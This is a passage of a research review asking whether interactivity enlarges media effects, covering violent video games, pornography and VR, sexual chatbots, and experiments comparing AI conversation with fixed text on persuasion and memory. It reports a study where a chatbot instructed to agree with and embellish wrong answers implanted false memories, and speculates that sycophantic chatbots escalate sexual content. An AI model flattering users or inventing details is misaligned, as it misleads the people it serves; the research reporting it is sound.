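Only one measure showed the predicted combined effect of playing and content. In a sorting task that measures how quickly people link words about themselves with other words, men who had played the violent mission associated themselves more with aggression than men who had watched it, and men who had played the bowling date associated themselves more with peacefulness. Playing may therefore make people see themselves as more like the content, at least for a few minutes. However, these associations did not explain the differences in hostility.

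These experiments give reasonable evidence that playing a game leaves people somewhat more worked up than watching it. The evidence that playing makes the violence itself more harmful is much weaker. Showing this requires four groups, who play or watch either a violent or a nonviolent game. Of the three experiments here that had all four, two found no such effect on aggression or hostility, and the third did not control the dose.

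### Rewarding and punishing the same act

All of these experiments remove the game's responses. In *The Effects of Reward and Punishment in Violent Video Games*, Carnagey and Anderson (2005) instead had everyone play and changed how the game responded. Students played one of three versions of the racing game Carmageddon 2 for 20 minutes. In the original, players earned points for running over pedestrians and wrecking other cars, while in a modified version they lost points for the same acts. The third version had no pedestrians, and the other drivers behaved passively.

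The three experiments, with 75, 66 and 141 students, each measured a different outcome. A questionnaire measured hostile feelings, and a word-completion task like Lin's measured aggressive thoughts. To measure aggressive behaviour, the researchers first gave students a scathing review of an essay they had written. The students then played a reaction game against the supposed reviewer and chose the volume and length of a noise blast the loser would hear.

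| | Violence rewarded | Violence punished | No violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile feelings (1 to 5) | 2.52 | 2.38 | 2.02 |
| Aggressive word completions | 21.0% | 17.5% | 15.7% |
| Noise score | 177.0 | 125.0 | 116.9 |

Both violent versions made students feel more hostile than the non-violent one, but only the rewarding version increased aggressive thoughts and the noise they inflicted. The difference in noise between the rewarding and punishing versions was modest (d = 0.38). These results suggest that violent images alone aren't enough to increase aggressive behaviour, and that how the game responds to the player's actions matters. All three versions were competitive and equally arousing, so competition and arousal cannot explain the pattern.

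But the rewards also changed how much violence players committed and saw. In the noise experiment, students who earned points for hitting pedestrians killed 65.6 of them on average, compared with 20.9 for students who lost points. Carnagey and Anderson acknowledge that the reward and the number of violent acts are confounded, and they argue that nobody can meaningfully separate the two in a video game. A researcher could at least try, for example by ending every session after the same number of collisions, or by showing recordings of rewarded and punished sessions to people who only watch, each paired with one player.

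Their results also point to a limitation of yoked controls. A game that rewards violence changes what the player does, and therefore what appears on the screen next. If responsive media do harm partly by leading people to choose more violence, an experiment that exposes players and watchers to the same amount will not measure that part of the harm.

### Virtual reality and flat screens

Virtual reality surrounds the player with the violence but doesn't necessarily make the game more responsive. In *Violent and non-violent virtual reality video games*, Drummond, Sauer and colleagues (2021) compared virtual reality with flat screens in two preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. In the first, 200 people played violent or non-violent games in virtual reality or on a flat screen. In the second, all 96 participants played a violent game.

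Virtual reality did not increase hostile feelings, aggressive thoughts or aggressive behaviour in either experiment. In the first, violent games increased aggressive thoughts in both formats, but not hostile feelings or aggressive behaviour. People who had more aggressive thoughts did not behave more aggressively. This is a problem for the general aggression model, which treats such thoughts as one of the main routes from violent media to violent acts.

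These results count against the idea that presence is what makes violent games harmful. They don't measure what control over events adds, because every participant played. The second experiment was also fairly small. With 48 people per format, it had an 80% chance of detecting a d of about 0.6, so it could have missed a small effect of virtual reality.

### How much there is to enlarge

Interactivity can account for at most a small harm if the total effect of violent games is small. Comparing the average effects of different media across existing studies doesn't settle how much interactivity adds. Polman and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.31 between violent television and antisocial behaviour, compared with 0.26 for violent games in the better studies and 0.14 in the others. Lin cites another comparison in which games had the larger effect, 0.30 compared with 0.17 for other violent media.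 These figures come from different sets of studies, with different people and measures of aggression, so the differences between them could be due to the methods rather than the medium.

The main evidence on long-term effects comes from studies that follow young people over time. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression Over Time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 such studies. According to Scientific American, the team selected studies that avoided criticisms of the field that Hull considered untrue. All the studies measured physical aggression and controlled for how aggressive the children had been at the start. Young people who played more violent games became slightly more aggressive, with an effect of about 0.08 to 0.11 on the scale of a correlation, depending on the controls.

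Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) argued in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships...* that Prescott and colleagues had missed some studies and reported a few effects as larger than the original papers did. Their own analysis covered 28 samples and about 21,000 young people, and found an average effect of 0.059. They then scored each study on good practices, such as using a standardised measure of aggression and independent ratings of how violent the games were. In the higher-scoring studies, the effect was 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero.

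They also found that the effect averaged 0.114 in papers that cited no contrary research and 0.032 in papers that cited some. This might mean researchers' expectations influence their results. Effects were slightly smaller over longer periods, the opposite of what one would expect if the harm built up.

Their conclusion depends partly on the threshold they chose. They had decided in advance to treat any effect below 0.10 as too small to matter in practice, and they report that one reviewer wanted about 0.04 and another 0.2. Researchers who believe in the effect can reply that a tiny average effect matters when millions of children play.

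Newer reviews have not ended the disagreement. Kim (2024), in *The effect of media violence on aggression*, combined 109 articles published between 2015 and 2022 and found that people exposed to more media violence had more aggressive feelings, thoughts and behaviour. That review covers all violent media, so it can't isolate the effect of games. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* reports that violent games have a negligible relationship with aggressive behaviour, a small one with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and a stronger one with desensitisation (reacting less to violence). *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games* suggests that the two camps are closer than they appear. When the whole range of effects is considered, rather than just whether the average is significant, the rival analyses all show that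 violent games increase aggressive behaviour in most settings, almost always by quite a small amount.

With effects this small, testing whether interactivity matters takes very large experiments. A correlation of 0.08 corresponds to a d of about 0.16. If half of that came from interactivity, an experiment would need about 2,450 players and 2,450 watchers to have an 80% chance of detecting that half. An experiment that also included the two non-violent groups would need almost 20,000 people in total. Short-term effects in the laboratory may well be larger than long-term ones, and Carnagey and Anderson put the average at a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3. But even if the correlation is 0.2 and half of it is due to interactivity, comparing players with watchers would take about 380 people in each group, whereas Lin's larger experiment had 169 people altogether.

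### Play records and assigned play

Surveys usually ask people how much they play, and people are bad at estimating it. For *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect on Aggressive Affect*, Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022) used the game companies' records instead. They followed 2,580 players of Apex Legends and Outriders for six weeks and asked them every two weeks how often they had felt angry. When people played more than usual, their anger over the next two weeks barely changed and, if anything, fell slightly. According to the central estimate, an Apex Legends player would need to play 50 more hours a day to lower their anger by half a point on a seven-point scale.

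The result is less certain than that impossible figure suggests. At the upper end of the confidence interval, an extra 1.6 hours a day would change an Apex Legends player's anger by half a point. The researchers measured anger with a single question, and fewer than 3% of the invited players agreed to take part. By the last survey, fewer than a quarter of the original participants remained.

In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) avoided self-selection by assigning participants to groups. According to PsyPost's *longitudinal study finds no evidence that violent video games lead to aggression*, one group played Grand Theft Auto V for at least half an hour a day for two months, another played the household simulation The Sims 3, and a control group played nothing. Participants had played few or no video games in the previous six months. The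 researchers compared a large set of tests and questionnaires from before and after, and found no evidence that the violent game had made players more aggressive. Unlike experiments lasting 15 or 20 minutes, the study provides evidence about repeated exposure, though adults who are new to gaming may react differently from teenagers who have played for years.

### The dispute over Czech adolescents

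The most recent argument concerns *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?* (2024), for which Lacko, Machackova and Smahel surveyed 3,010 Czech adolescents up to four times, six months apart. Their method separates two questions that earlier studies often mixed. The between-person question is whether teenagers who generally play more violent games are also generally more aggressive. The within-person question is whether a given teenager becomes more aggressive after playing more violent games than usual. The within-person question is closer to asking whether the games cause aggression, because stable differences between teenagers, such as temperament, can't explain a change in one of them.

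Lacko and colleagues found that people who played more violent games tended to be more aggressive, but an increase in a person's violent play did not predict a later change in their aggression or empathy.

Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026). Their objections included the amount of missing data, how Lacko and colleagues had measured violent play, and a model they considered too complicated. Only 1,052 participants were left in the fourth survey, so the concern about missing data is understandable. Between persons, the reanalysis again found a positive relationship between violent play and aggression, this time a strong one. Within persons, more violent play was followed by less aggression, but also by less cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others feel.

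In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (2026), Lacko and colleagues replied that the effect on empathy disappeared under a stricter version of Teng and Bushman's own model. They also found errors in the reanalysed data, such as an average violence rating of 4 for a participant whose games were rated 2, 4 and 3. They conceded that some of their own results depended on how they scored violent play, but said none of the alternatives consistently supported the general aggression model.

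Teng and Bushman argue that most of the harm may have occurred before the study began, in which case it would appear only as a difference between teenagers. That is possible, but the same difference would appear if aggressive teenagers preferred violent games. The two sides agree more about change within a person than their tone suggests, since neither found that a teenager who played more violent games than usual became more aggressive afterwards.

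### Interactivity before the US Supreme Court

California banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors in 2005. The games industry challenged the law, and the US Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011). One of the state's arguments was that games pose special dangers because the player takes part in the violence and determines how it turns out.

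Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a majority of five justices, did not accept that interactivity made games a special case. He wrote that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding the course of a story since at least 1969. He considered taking part in the violence "more a matter of degree than of kind", because good literature also draws readers in and makes them identify with the characters. He also found the research unconvincing, because most of it was correlational and Anderson had conceded in a similar lawsuit that the effects of violent games were about the same size as those of violent television. California had to prove that the games caused harm in order to restrict speech, so ambiguous evidence counted against the law.

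Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it did not define violent games clearly enough. He thought the majority had too quickly dismissed the possibility that playing them "may be very different from anything that we have seen before". He compared someone reading about the axe murder in Crime and Punishment with a player who decides to kill the victim, swings an imaginary axe, and sees and hears the result in realistic detail. His example combines choice, bodily movement and vivid images. The later virtual reality experiments give some reason to doubt that vividness adds much, but they don't show what choosing to kill adds.

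Justice Stephen Breyer dissented and would have upheld the law. The studies he cited to show that games could do more harm than passive media included the playground experiment by Polman and colleagues, whose comparison of playing with watching was based on 18 boys.

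## Studies of pornography, from film to virtual reality and chatbots

Research on the effects of pornography goes back to the 1970s, and most of it concerns films, magazines and online videos that are the same for every viewer. Virtual reality makes such material more immersive, and games and chatbots make it more responsive. There is little direct evidence on what responsiveness adds. The virtual reality experiments compare two kinds of recorded film, neither of which reacts to the viewer. In the experiments on sexual games, every participant plays, so the results can't show how playing differs from watching.

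### Films, magazines and online video

The most disputed question is whether pornography contributes to sexual aggression. *A meta-analysis of pornography consumption and actual acts of sexual aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) pooled 22 studies from seven countries and found that people who used more pornography were more likely to have committed sexual aggression. This was true of men and women, in the United States and elsewhere, and in both one-off surveys and studies that followed people over time. The link was stronger for verbal than for physical aggression.

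By contrast, *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (Ferguson and Hartley, 2020) found no link between non-violent pornography and sexual aggression, and only a weak correlation for violent pornography. Long-term studies provided particularly weak evidence. Effects tended to be smaller in better-designed studies and larger in studies that cited research one-sidedly. Ferguson also co-wrote the sceptical analysis of long-term research on violent games, which reported the same two patterns.

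In *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts, feelings, attitudes*, Burnay, Kepes and Bushman (2022) found that exposure to sexualised media, including pornography, was associated with more aggressive thoughts and behaviour, more sexist attitudes and more acceptance of rape myths, which are false beliefs that excuse rape or blame its victims. These links were stronger when the material was also violent.

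All three reviews connect violent pornography with aggression to some degree. They differ more on non-violent material and on whether a correlation reflects an effect of pornography. One difficulty is that many surveys measure only how often people watch pornography, without separating violent from non-violent content. *Pornography Violence Exposure Scale*, published in October 2026, offers a questionnaire that measures violent content separately. Much of the research also fails to distinguish consensual rough sex from assault.

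Ferguson and Hartley add that sexual aggression has tended to be lower where pornography is more available. This counts against a large harmful effect on whole populations, but policing, attitudes and other factors may also vary with availability.

The evidence on relationships is more consistent, at least for men. A 2017 meta-analysis by Tokunaga, Kraus and colleagues examined satisfaction with sex and relationships. It covered 50 studies and more than 50,000 people in ten countries, according to the anti-pornography campaign group Fight the New Drug. Pornography use was associated with lower satisfaction in surveys, long-term studies and experiments. One of the researchers acknowledged in an interview with PsyPost (2017) that dissatisfied people may also turn to pornography, but argued that agreement across the three kinds of study points to a negative effect on men.

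The experiments are the strongest part of that argument, although they do not measure the relationship as a whole. Dolan (2025) describes one in which heterosexual men who watched a sexually explicit film then rated their partners lower than men who watched non-sexual content did. But a man may judge his partner less favourably just after such a film without becoming less happy with her over the following year.

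In a newer meta-analysis of 21 studies, *Gender differences in pornography use and sexual health outcomes*, Laleh and Yıldız Karaahmet (2026) found that male users of pornography had lower sexual satisfaction than female users. This comparison between men and women doesn't show whether either group would be more satisfied without pornography.

### Selection, self-report and ethics

A man who is already hostile to women may seek out violent pornography, and a couple whose sex life has faded may use more pornography of any kind. Such selection also makes media hard to compare, because the same people often use several. Petrova (2026), in *New study reveals an unexpected difference between casual and compulsive pornography viewers*, reports on a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people in which those who watched pornography were also more likely to engage in interactive sexual behaviour online,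 such as sexting. If users of sexual chatbots have unusual attitudes, those attitudes might come from years of watching videos.

Most studies also rely on people's reports of their own viewing, and the answers vary with the question. Way, Grubbs and Kraus (2026), in *The Landscape of Pornography Use by Men in the United States*, cite a 2022 national survey in which 43% of men said they had seen an "X-rated movie" in the past year. When the survey asked about pornography and listed websites, books and magazines as well as films, 65% said they had looked at some. Across 15 studies published between 2010 and 2017, the share of men who watched weekly ranged from 18.4% to 95%.

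Findings about behaviour can also point in opposite directions. In US survey data from 1973 to 2010, unmarried men who used pornography were slightly more likely than other unmarried men to use condoms. Among unmarried adults aged 18 to 24 surveyed between 2008 and 2018, those who had seen a pornographic film were less likely to have used a condom. Way and colleagues also list positive associations, including sexual learning and greater intimacy, but note that most research has looked for harm. The research relies mainly on one-off surveys of people who were easy to recruit.

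Experiments would deal with selection, but researchers cannot ethically assign people to watch violent pornography for years to see whether they commit assault. Instead, they use short exposures and harmless substitutes for aggression, and they can recruit only people who are willing to watch pornography in a laboratory. *Erobots as research tools* argues that the limits of laboratory and field studies call some of the foundations of sex research into question. It proposes using artificial partners, such as intimate chatbots and sex robots, to overcome some of these limits. An artificial partner could follow the same instructions with every participant, which a human partner could not reliably do.

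### Virtual reality against a flat screen

In a virtual reality film, the picture follows the viewer's head movements but nothing else responds, so comparing it with flat video mainly tests immersion. *Virtual Reality Pornography* (Evans, 2022) reviewed 23 publications. Nine reported empirical studies, and four of those compared the two formats.

For *The impact of virtual reality versus 2D pornography on sexual arousal* (2019), Elsey, van Andel and colleagues showed 95 heterosexual adults pornography either in virtual reality or on a flat screen. Everyone saw scenes filmed from both an onlooker's and a participant's point of view. Men, but not women, found virtual reality more arousing than flat video, though this difference between the sexes was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Both sexes found the participant's point of view more arousing in both formats.

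In that last result, viewers responded more strongly when the camera angle made them seem to be taking part, even though they could not influence the scene. An interactive version could gain some of its effect in the same way. To find out what control adds, researchers would need to film the static version from the same point of view.

Simon and Greitemeyer had 60 men in Austria watch explicit videos in both formats. According to Evans, the men were more aroused in virtual reality, both by their own ratings and by skin conductance, a measure of sweating. The effects were medium to large. Skin conductance was also higher during the second video, so both format and viewing order affected the results.

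Skin conductance rises with many strong feelings, so it is a poor measure of sexual arousal on its own. *Expressions of consent and pleasure* reports how people responded to short clips made for sex research, in which a performer appeared engaged, ambiguous or distressed. Participants' general arousal averaged 68 out of 100 for the distress clip and 50 for the engaged one, but their sexual arousal was highest for the engaged one.

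Unlike Elsey and colleagues, Milani and colleagues found that women were more aroused by erotica in virtual reality, with medium to large effects. They showed 38 women material made with women in mind, which may explain the disagreement. The study designs may also have contributed, since each of Milani's participants saw both formats, whereas Elsey's team had only about 24 women per format and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

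*VR Porn as "Empathy Machine"?* (Dekker, Wenzlaff and colleagues, 2020) examined intimacy. Fifty men watched two pornographic films on consecutive days, one in virtual reality and the other on a flat screen, in random order. In virtual reality they felt more desired, more flirted with, more often looked in the eye and more connected with the performers, and they had a stronger urge to interact with them. The eye contact they perceived was correlated with the level of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, in their saliva, but this doesn't establish that oxytocin produced the feeling of closeness.

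The men felt flirted with, although the people on screen had been looking into a camera, possibly years earlier. In a parasocial relationship, a lasting one-sided bond with a media figure, people can likewise feel noticed when no one is noticing them. But these men reported a feeling after one film, not a lasting bond. The researchers told PsyPost (2021) that whether this intimacy is harmful or safe remains an open question. They want studies of habitual use and suggest that the films might help treat sexual problems.

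Evans found no study that followed viewers of virtual reality pornography over time. Greater arousal might lead people to watch more, or they might get used to the format within a few weeks. Elsey and colleagues think their results should temper fears that virtual reality will greatly worsen compulsive viewing, since immersion was probably not the strongest influence on arousal. Their inference is reasonable but limited, because they measured arousal on only one occasion and did not measure compulsive viewing.

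### Playing a sexual game

In *Sexual Priming, Gender Stereotyping, and Likelihood to Sexually Harass*, Yao, Mahood and Linz (2009) tested a game in which the player's actions do affect what happens. They randomly assigned 74 male students to play one of three games for 25 minutes. In Leisure Suit Larry: Magna Cum Laude, a comic game with nudity, the player is an awkward college student who tries to win over a series of women. The two comparison games were a version of The Sims, which has social life but no explicit content, and a Pac-Man game, which has neither.

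The students then decided as quickly as they could whether strings of letters were real words. Recognizing a word faster suggests that the idea is already on someone's mind. The students also read ten scenarios in which a man could exploit a woman sexually, for example by granting a subordinate's request in return for sex, and rated how likely they would be to do so.

| | Leisure Suit Larry | The Sims | Pac-Man |
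|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise sexual words | 562 ms | 663 ms | 646 ms |
| Time to recognise degrading words for women | 571 ms | 656 ms | 651 ms |
| Self-rated likelihood of harassing (29 to 203) | 105.4 | 82.9 | 91.1 |

Players of the three games recognised neutral words equally fast, so the sexual game had not simply made its players more alert. A sexual game would be expected to bring sexual words to mind. The differences in harassment scores are more troubling, with an effect size (d) of about 0.9 for the sexual game compared with The Sims and 0.5 compared with Pac-Man. These figures are the differences divided by the standard deviation of all the scores (26.07).

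Yao and colleagues consider this result particularly strong because men have an incentive to hide such intentions. But students who had just spent 25 minutes playing a crude comedy game may have answered in the same spirit. They were also describing what they might do in an imaginary situation, and nobody checked whether the difference lasted until the next day.

Yao and colleagues expected interactivity to strengthen the effect, for much the same reasons given in theories of violent games, but they had no yoked control group to test this. They do recognise a related difficulty, that two people who play the same game may see different content.

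Static media can produce similar short-term effects. Yao and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Rudman and Borgida, in which men who had seen television adverts portraying women as sex objects then behaved in a more sexualised way while interviewing a woman. Observed behaviour is a better outcome measure than a self-rating. *Effects of sexualized video games on online sexual harassment* (2019) reports an experiment in which 211 people played a game with either sexualised or non-sexualised female characters and could then send sexist jokes to a partner. That design isolates the effect of the characters' appearance, but again everyone played, so it doesn't test the effect of interactivity.

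### AI-generated images and sexual chatbots

The best figures on who uses AI for sexual purposes come from Germany. In late 2024, Döring, Mikhailova and Mohseni surveyed 2,658 adults there about their sexual uses of AI in the previous 12 months (*Prevalence of AI-Supported Sexual Activities Among Adults in Germany*, 2026). Participants rated their satisfaction with each activity they had tried from 1 to 5.

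| | All | Men | Women | Aged 18–39 | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed AI-generated pornography | 20.2% | 29.8% | 10.5% | 36.1% | 3.40 |
| Created AI-generated pornography | 11.3% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 27.6% | 3.65 |
| Had sexual interactions with an AI | 14.1% | 20.5% | 7.7% | 33.6% | 3.69 |

Use fell steeply with age, and only 2.4% of people aged 60 or over reported sexual interactions with an AI. These percentages may be too high for the country as a whole, because the participants belonged to a paid online panel and only 5.6% of the members invited opened the survey. People comfortable with technology and with questions about sex were probably more likely to take part. The survey also did not separate romantic from sexual conversations.

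Satisfaction was higher for the two activities that give the user some influence over the content. Döring and colleagues consider the differences small and describe the confidence intervals as largely overlapping. However, the interval for sexual interactions (3.56 to 3.83) lies entirely above the one for viewing (3.28 to 3.52), so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Selection is a more likely explanation, because far fewer people had tried sexual interactions than had viewed images, and those who had may have been the most inclined to enjoy them.

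Willoughby and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,969 American adults for *Artificial connections* and also found that use was fairly common, especially among people in their twenties. PsyPost reported a link between romantic use of AI and poorer mental health, but either could cause the other. Evans describes an earlier survey of 8,004 American adults in which people with more anxiety and depression were more likely to use sexual technology, perhaps as a distraction, but lonelier people were less likely to.

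Some studies in this area assign conditions at random, but they use static material. In *Anti-AI Bias Toward Couple Images and Couple Counseling*, Döring and Mohseni (2025) showed the participants in the German survey romantic pictures of couples, labelled either as photographs or as AI-generated. Participants rated the same pictures less favourably when they were labelled as AI-generated (d = 0.21). They also gave lower ratings to excerpts from a counselling session about sexuality when they believed the counsellor was an AI (d = 0.23). In an earlier experiment by Marini and colleagues, 108 people rated pictures of models in swimwear or underwear as less sexually arousing when told that an AI had made them (d = 0.43).

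These results complicate any comparison between a sexual chatbot and an erotic story by a human author. Knowing that the partner is a machine might reduce arousal while receiving replies to one's own messages increases it, and the two effects could cancel out. Researchers should therefore use the same AI system to generate the fixed story and the chat, and tell readers that the story is AI-generated.

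Banks and Van Ouytsel (2020), in *Cybersex with human- and machine-cued partners*, compared actual sexual chats with partners presented as human or as machines. The artificial partner put some people off but suited others. Because both versions were conversations, the comparison concerns the partner's apparent nature and does not show what conversation adds to reading. None of the studies described here compared a sexual chat with a fixed text. In January 2025, *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* said that no reliable source yet described how or why people have sexual chats with AI, or what the consequences are.

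### Requests, consent and escalation

People who browse a video site choose from what others have made, while an image generator produces what the user describes, including things that too few people want for a studio to film. The German survey shows that many adults use such tools, but not how months of use affect them. In the 1980s, Zillmann and Bryant proposed that people who watch a lot of pornography gradually come to prefer less common material in search of more excitement. Content made on request could speed up this shift by removing the delay between wanting something and finding it. It could also slow the shift if people who get exactly what they like stop searching. Testing either idea would require following users over time and recording their requests. Making sexual images of a real person without permission harms that person whether or not it changes the user.

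A chatbot can also appear to consent to everything. Performers in most films seem willing too, but with each other, whereas a chatbot appears to say yes to the user. A common theory is that people learn sexual scripts from pornography and later apply them, so someone who never meets a refusal might become worse at expecting or recognising one. But users may treat the exchange as fiction, and putting wishes into words could be practice for talking to a partner. Viewers of the research clips were most sexually aroused when the performer was clearly engaged, which suggests that signs of willingness matter to them, but this is only indirect evidence. None of the experiments described here varied whether a chatbot agreed, hesitated or declined and then measured how people treated a human partner. In 2021, *Sexual Interaction in Digital Contexts and Its Implications for Sexual Health* noted that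 researchers had not yet investigated consent in virtual reality pornography either.

Escalation towards more explicit or extreme material can begin with a user's request or with the system offering it unprompted. A sycophantic chatbot could blur this distinction by treating a hint as a request. Lafortune and colleagues studied an escalation fixed in advance, in which a virtual character's behaviour became more sexual over six scenes. The 39 participants included 23 people with a strong aversion to sexual situations, whose distress increased from scene to scene, but the character's behaviour could not adjust to it. A responsive system could slow down when a user became distressed, or it could keep escalating because it had treated an earlier message as encouragement.

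Surveys that ask how often people use sexual chatbots cannot distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would need complete conversations that show whether the user or the chatbot introduced each change. Conversations do not always become more explicit. *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* quotes a user who wanted an explicit role-play but took things slowly and ended up with "a very touching platonic story". Other users start with erotica but keep using the chatbots for something closer to companionship.

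## Experiments that compare talking with an AI and reading a fixed text

Researchers who study persuasion and memory have compared talking with an AI to reading a fixed text, which researchers who study sexual chatbots have not done. They usually use the same language model to write both versions and randomly assign participants to talk or read. These experiments are the most direct evidence of what interactivity adds. Most measure opinions, intentions or memories within minutes, so they provide only indirect evidence about distress or other lasting harm.

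### Experiments in which conversation had the larger effect

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest comparison, in experiments on political persuasion. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. A model then tried to persuade them, either in conversation or with a single 200-word message. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than a message written by GPT-4o, an increase of 41% (a live-to-static ratio of 1.41). With GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.60 points, or 52% (a ratio of 1.52). These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10. The static effect is well above zero, so the ratios aren't inflated by a tiny denominator.

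An experiment on false memories found a bigger advantage. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery. One group then filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false details. For example, one mentioned where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. A scripted chatbot asked a second group the same questions one at a time. A generative chatbot asked a third group the same questions and commented on each answer. The control group saw no misleading questions. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people misremembered.

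| | Straight afterwards | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Misleading form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first test, the generative chatbot produced more false memories than the form (p = 0.01) and the scripted chatbot (p = 0.04). The scripted chatbot and the form did not differ significantly, so presenting the questions in a chat window made little difference alone. Subtracting the control group's errors leaves an effect of 25.6 points for the generative chatbot and 10.8 for the form, a ratio of 2.4. This ratio is imprecise because the study had only 200 participants. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 5.5 if the four groups were the same size. A week later the ratio was 1.9.

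The generative chatbot also gave people more misinformation. Chan and colleagues had instructed it to agree with each answer and reinforce it. When someone wrongly confirmed the detail about the car, the chatbot praised the answer and added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces. A form that displayed the same praise and invented details after every "yes" would be barely interactive, yet it might have distorted memory just as much. The experiment shows that a sycophantic interviewer can distort memory, which other experiments on sycophancy examine more directly. But because no group used such a form, it can't show how much of the distortion requires a live conversation.

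*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also compared chatbots with political videos. It tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI against campaign advertisements, and the chatbots were more persuasive. In the immigration part of the study, the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while people could talk to the chatbot for up to 500 seconds. The comparison might help a campaign manager decide how to spend money, but the chatbot and the video differed in length, medium and author as well as in responsiveness, so it can't isolate the effect of interactivity.

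### Experiments that found little or no advantage

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, expected conversation to persuade people more than a written message, but found no evidence that it did. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against participants' positions by writing a generic message, writing a message tailored to the person, arguing with them over six turns, or conducting a six-turn motivational interview. Motivational interviewing is a counselling technique that encourages people to voice their own reasons to change.

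Most versions shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the motivational interview would be the strongest, but it was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect. The interview is a useful test of self-persuasion because the interviewer added no information to what participants brought up themselves. Putting their own reasons into words did not change their attitudes much. They may have had few reasons to change their minds, since they already disagreed with the chatbot on the topic. The sleepless woman's case is different because the reasons she would list support the fear she already has.

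A study of health messages found a similar result. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025), 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer rated how likely they were to take a test in the next year. Some read a leaflet by medical experts, some read a message that GPT-4.1 had tailored to their age, gender and other details, and some chatted with GPT-4.1. The control group read a short story. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on the task.

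Compared with the control group, the chat raised the intention to take a stool test by 13.8 points out of 100, the AI-written message by 12.9 and the leaflet by 7.5. The chat's effect was 1.8 times the leaflet's but only 1.07 times the AI-written message's. If the trial had not included the AI-written message, the chat's advantage over the leaflet would have looked like a benefit of conversation, though it came almost entirely from a more persuasive text. For colonoscopy, a more invasive test, neither AI version did better than the leaflet.

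Sehgal and colleagues point out that not finding a difference does not show that the two formats are equally effective. Their 90% interval for the stool test runs from 3.1 points in favour of the message to 4.8 points in favour of the chat, so the chat's effect could plausibly have been about a third larger. They told the chat group that they would be talking to an AI, but did not tell the readers who had written their text. A bias against AI advice, like the one in the German counselling experiment, could therefore have reduced the chat's effect. The chatbot was supposed to use motivational interviewing but mostly gave information, and one that interviewed better might have had a larger effect.

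Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, used the same fact-checked list of ten arguments about immigration, five for each side, with three groups. In the first, a chatbot drew on the list to try to move Americans with a definite view towards the middle of a seven-point scale. The second group read the list itself. The third group talked with another participant, who had seen the list and would earn a dollar for changing their partner's mind. The readers moved furthest on average, followed by the people who talked to the chatbot, but none of the differences between groups was significant. People enjoyed the chatbot most and felt that it dealt best with their own concerns.

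This experiment had no untreated group, so it doesn't give a live-to-static ratio. Because Walter also excluded people who began at the midpoint, some of the movement towards the middle would probably have happened without persuasion. The comparison between groups is still fair, since chance movement should affect all three equally.

A small study of recycling and public transport again found a gap between enjoying a conversation and learning from it. Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, presented the same five arguments and facts as an essay, a chat or a text-based adventure game. Eleven of the 14 people who chatted said the topic had become more important to them, compared with four of the 14 who read the essay. But 29% of each group said they were more likely to act on it. People who played the game thought they had learned less than the essay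 readers did, yet they scored higher on a quiz the next day. The groups were too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the results illustrate why researchers should not rely on people's own impressions of how much a chatbot has changed or taught them, particularly when the format is enjoyable.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* and a 2022 study by Wang and Tanes-Ehle also found little or no advantage for conversation.

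### Taking a persuasive dialogue apart

Costello and colleagues separated the parts of a conversation more thoroughly than the other researchers did, by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. A model condensed each participant's conspiracy theory into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it at about 81 out of 100 on average. In the first experiment, 1,290 people then talked with GPT-4, which tried to persuade most of them to abandon their theory.

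| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI's persuasive aim disclosed in advance | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told not to use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

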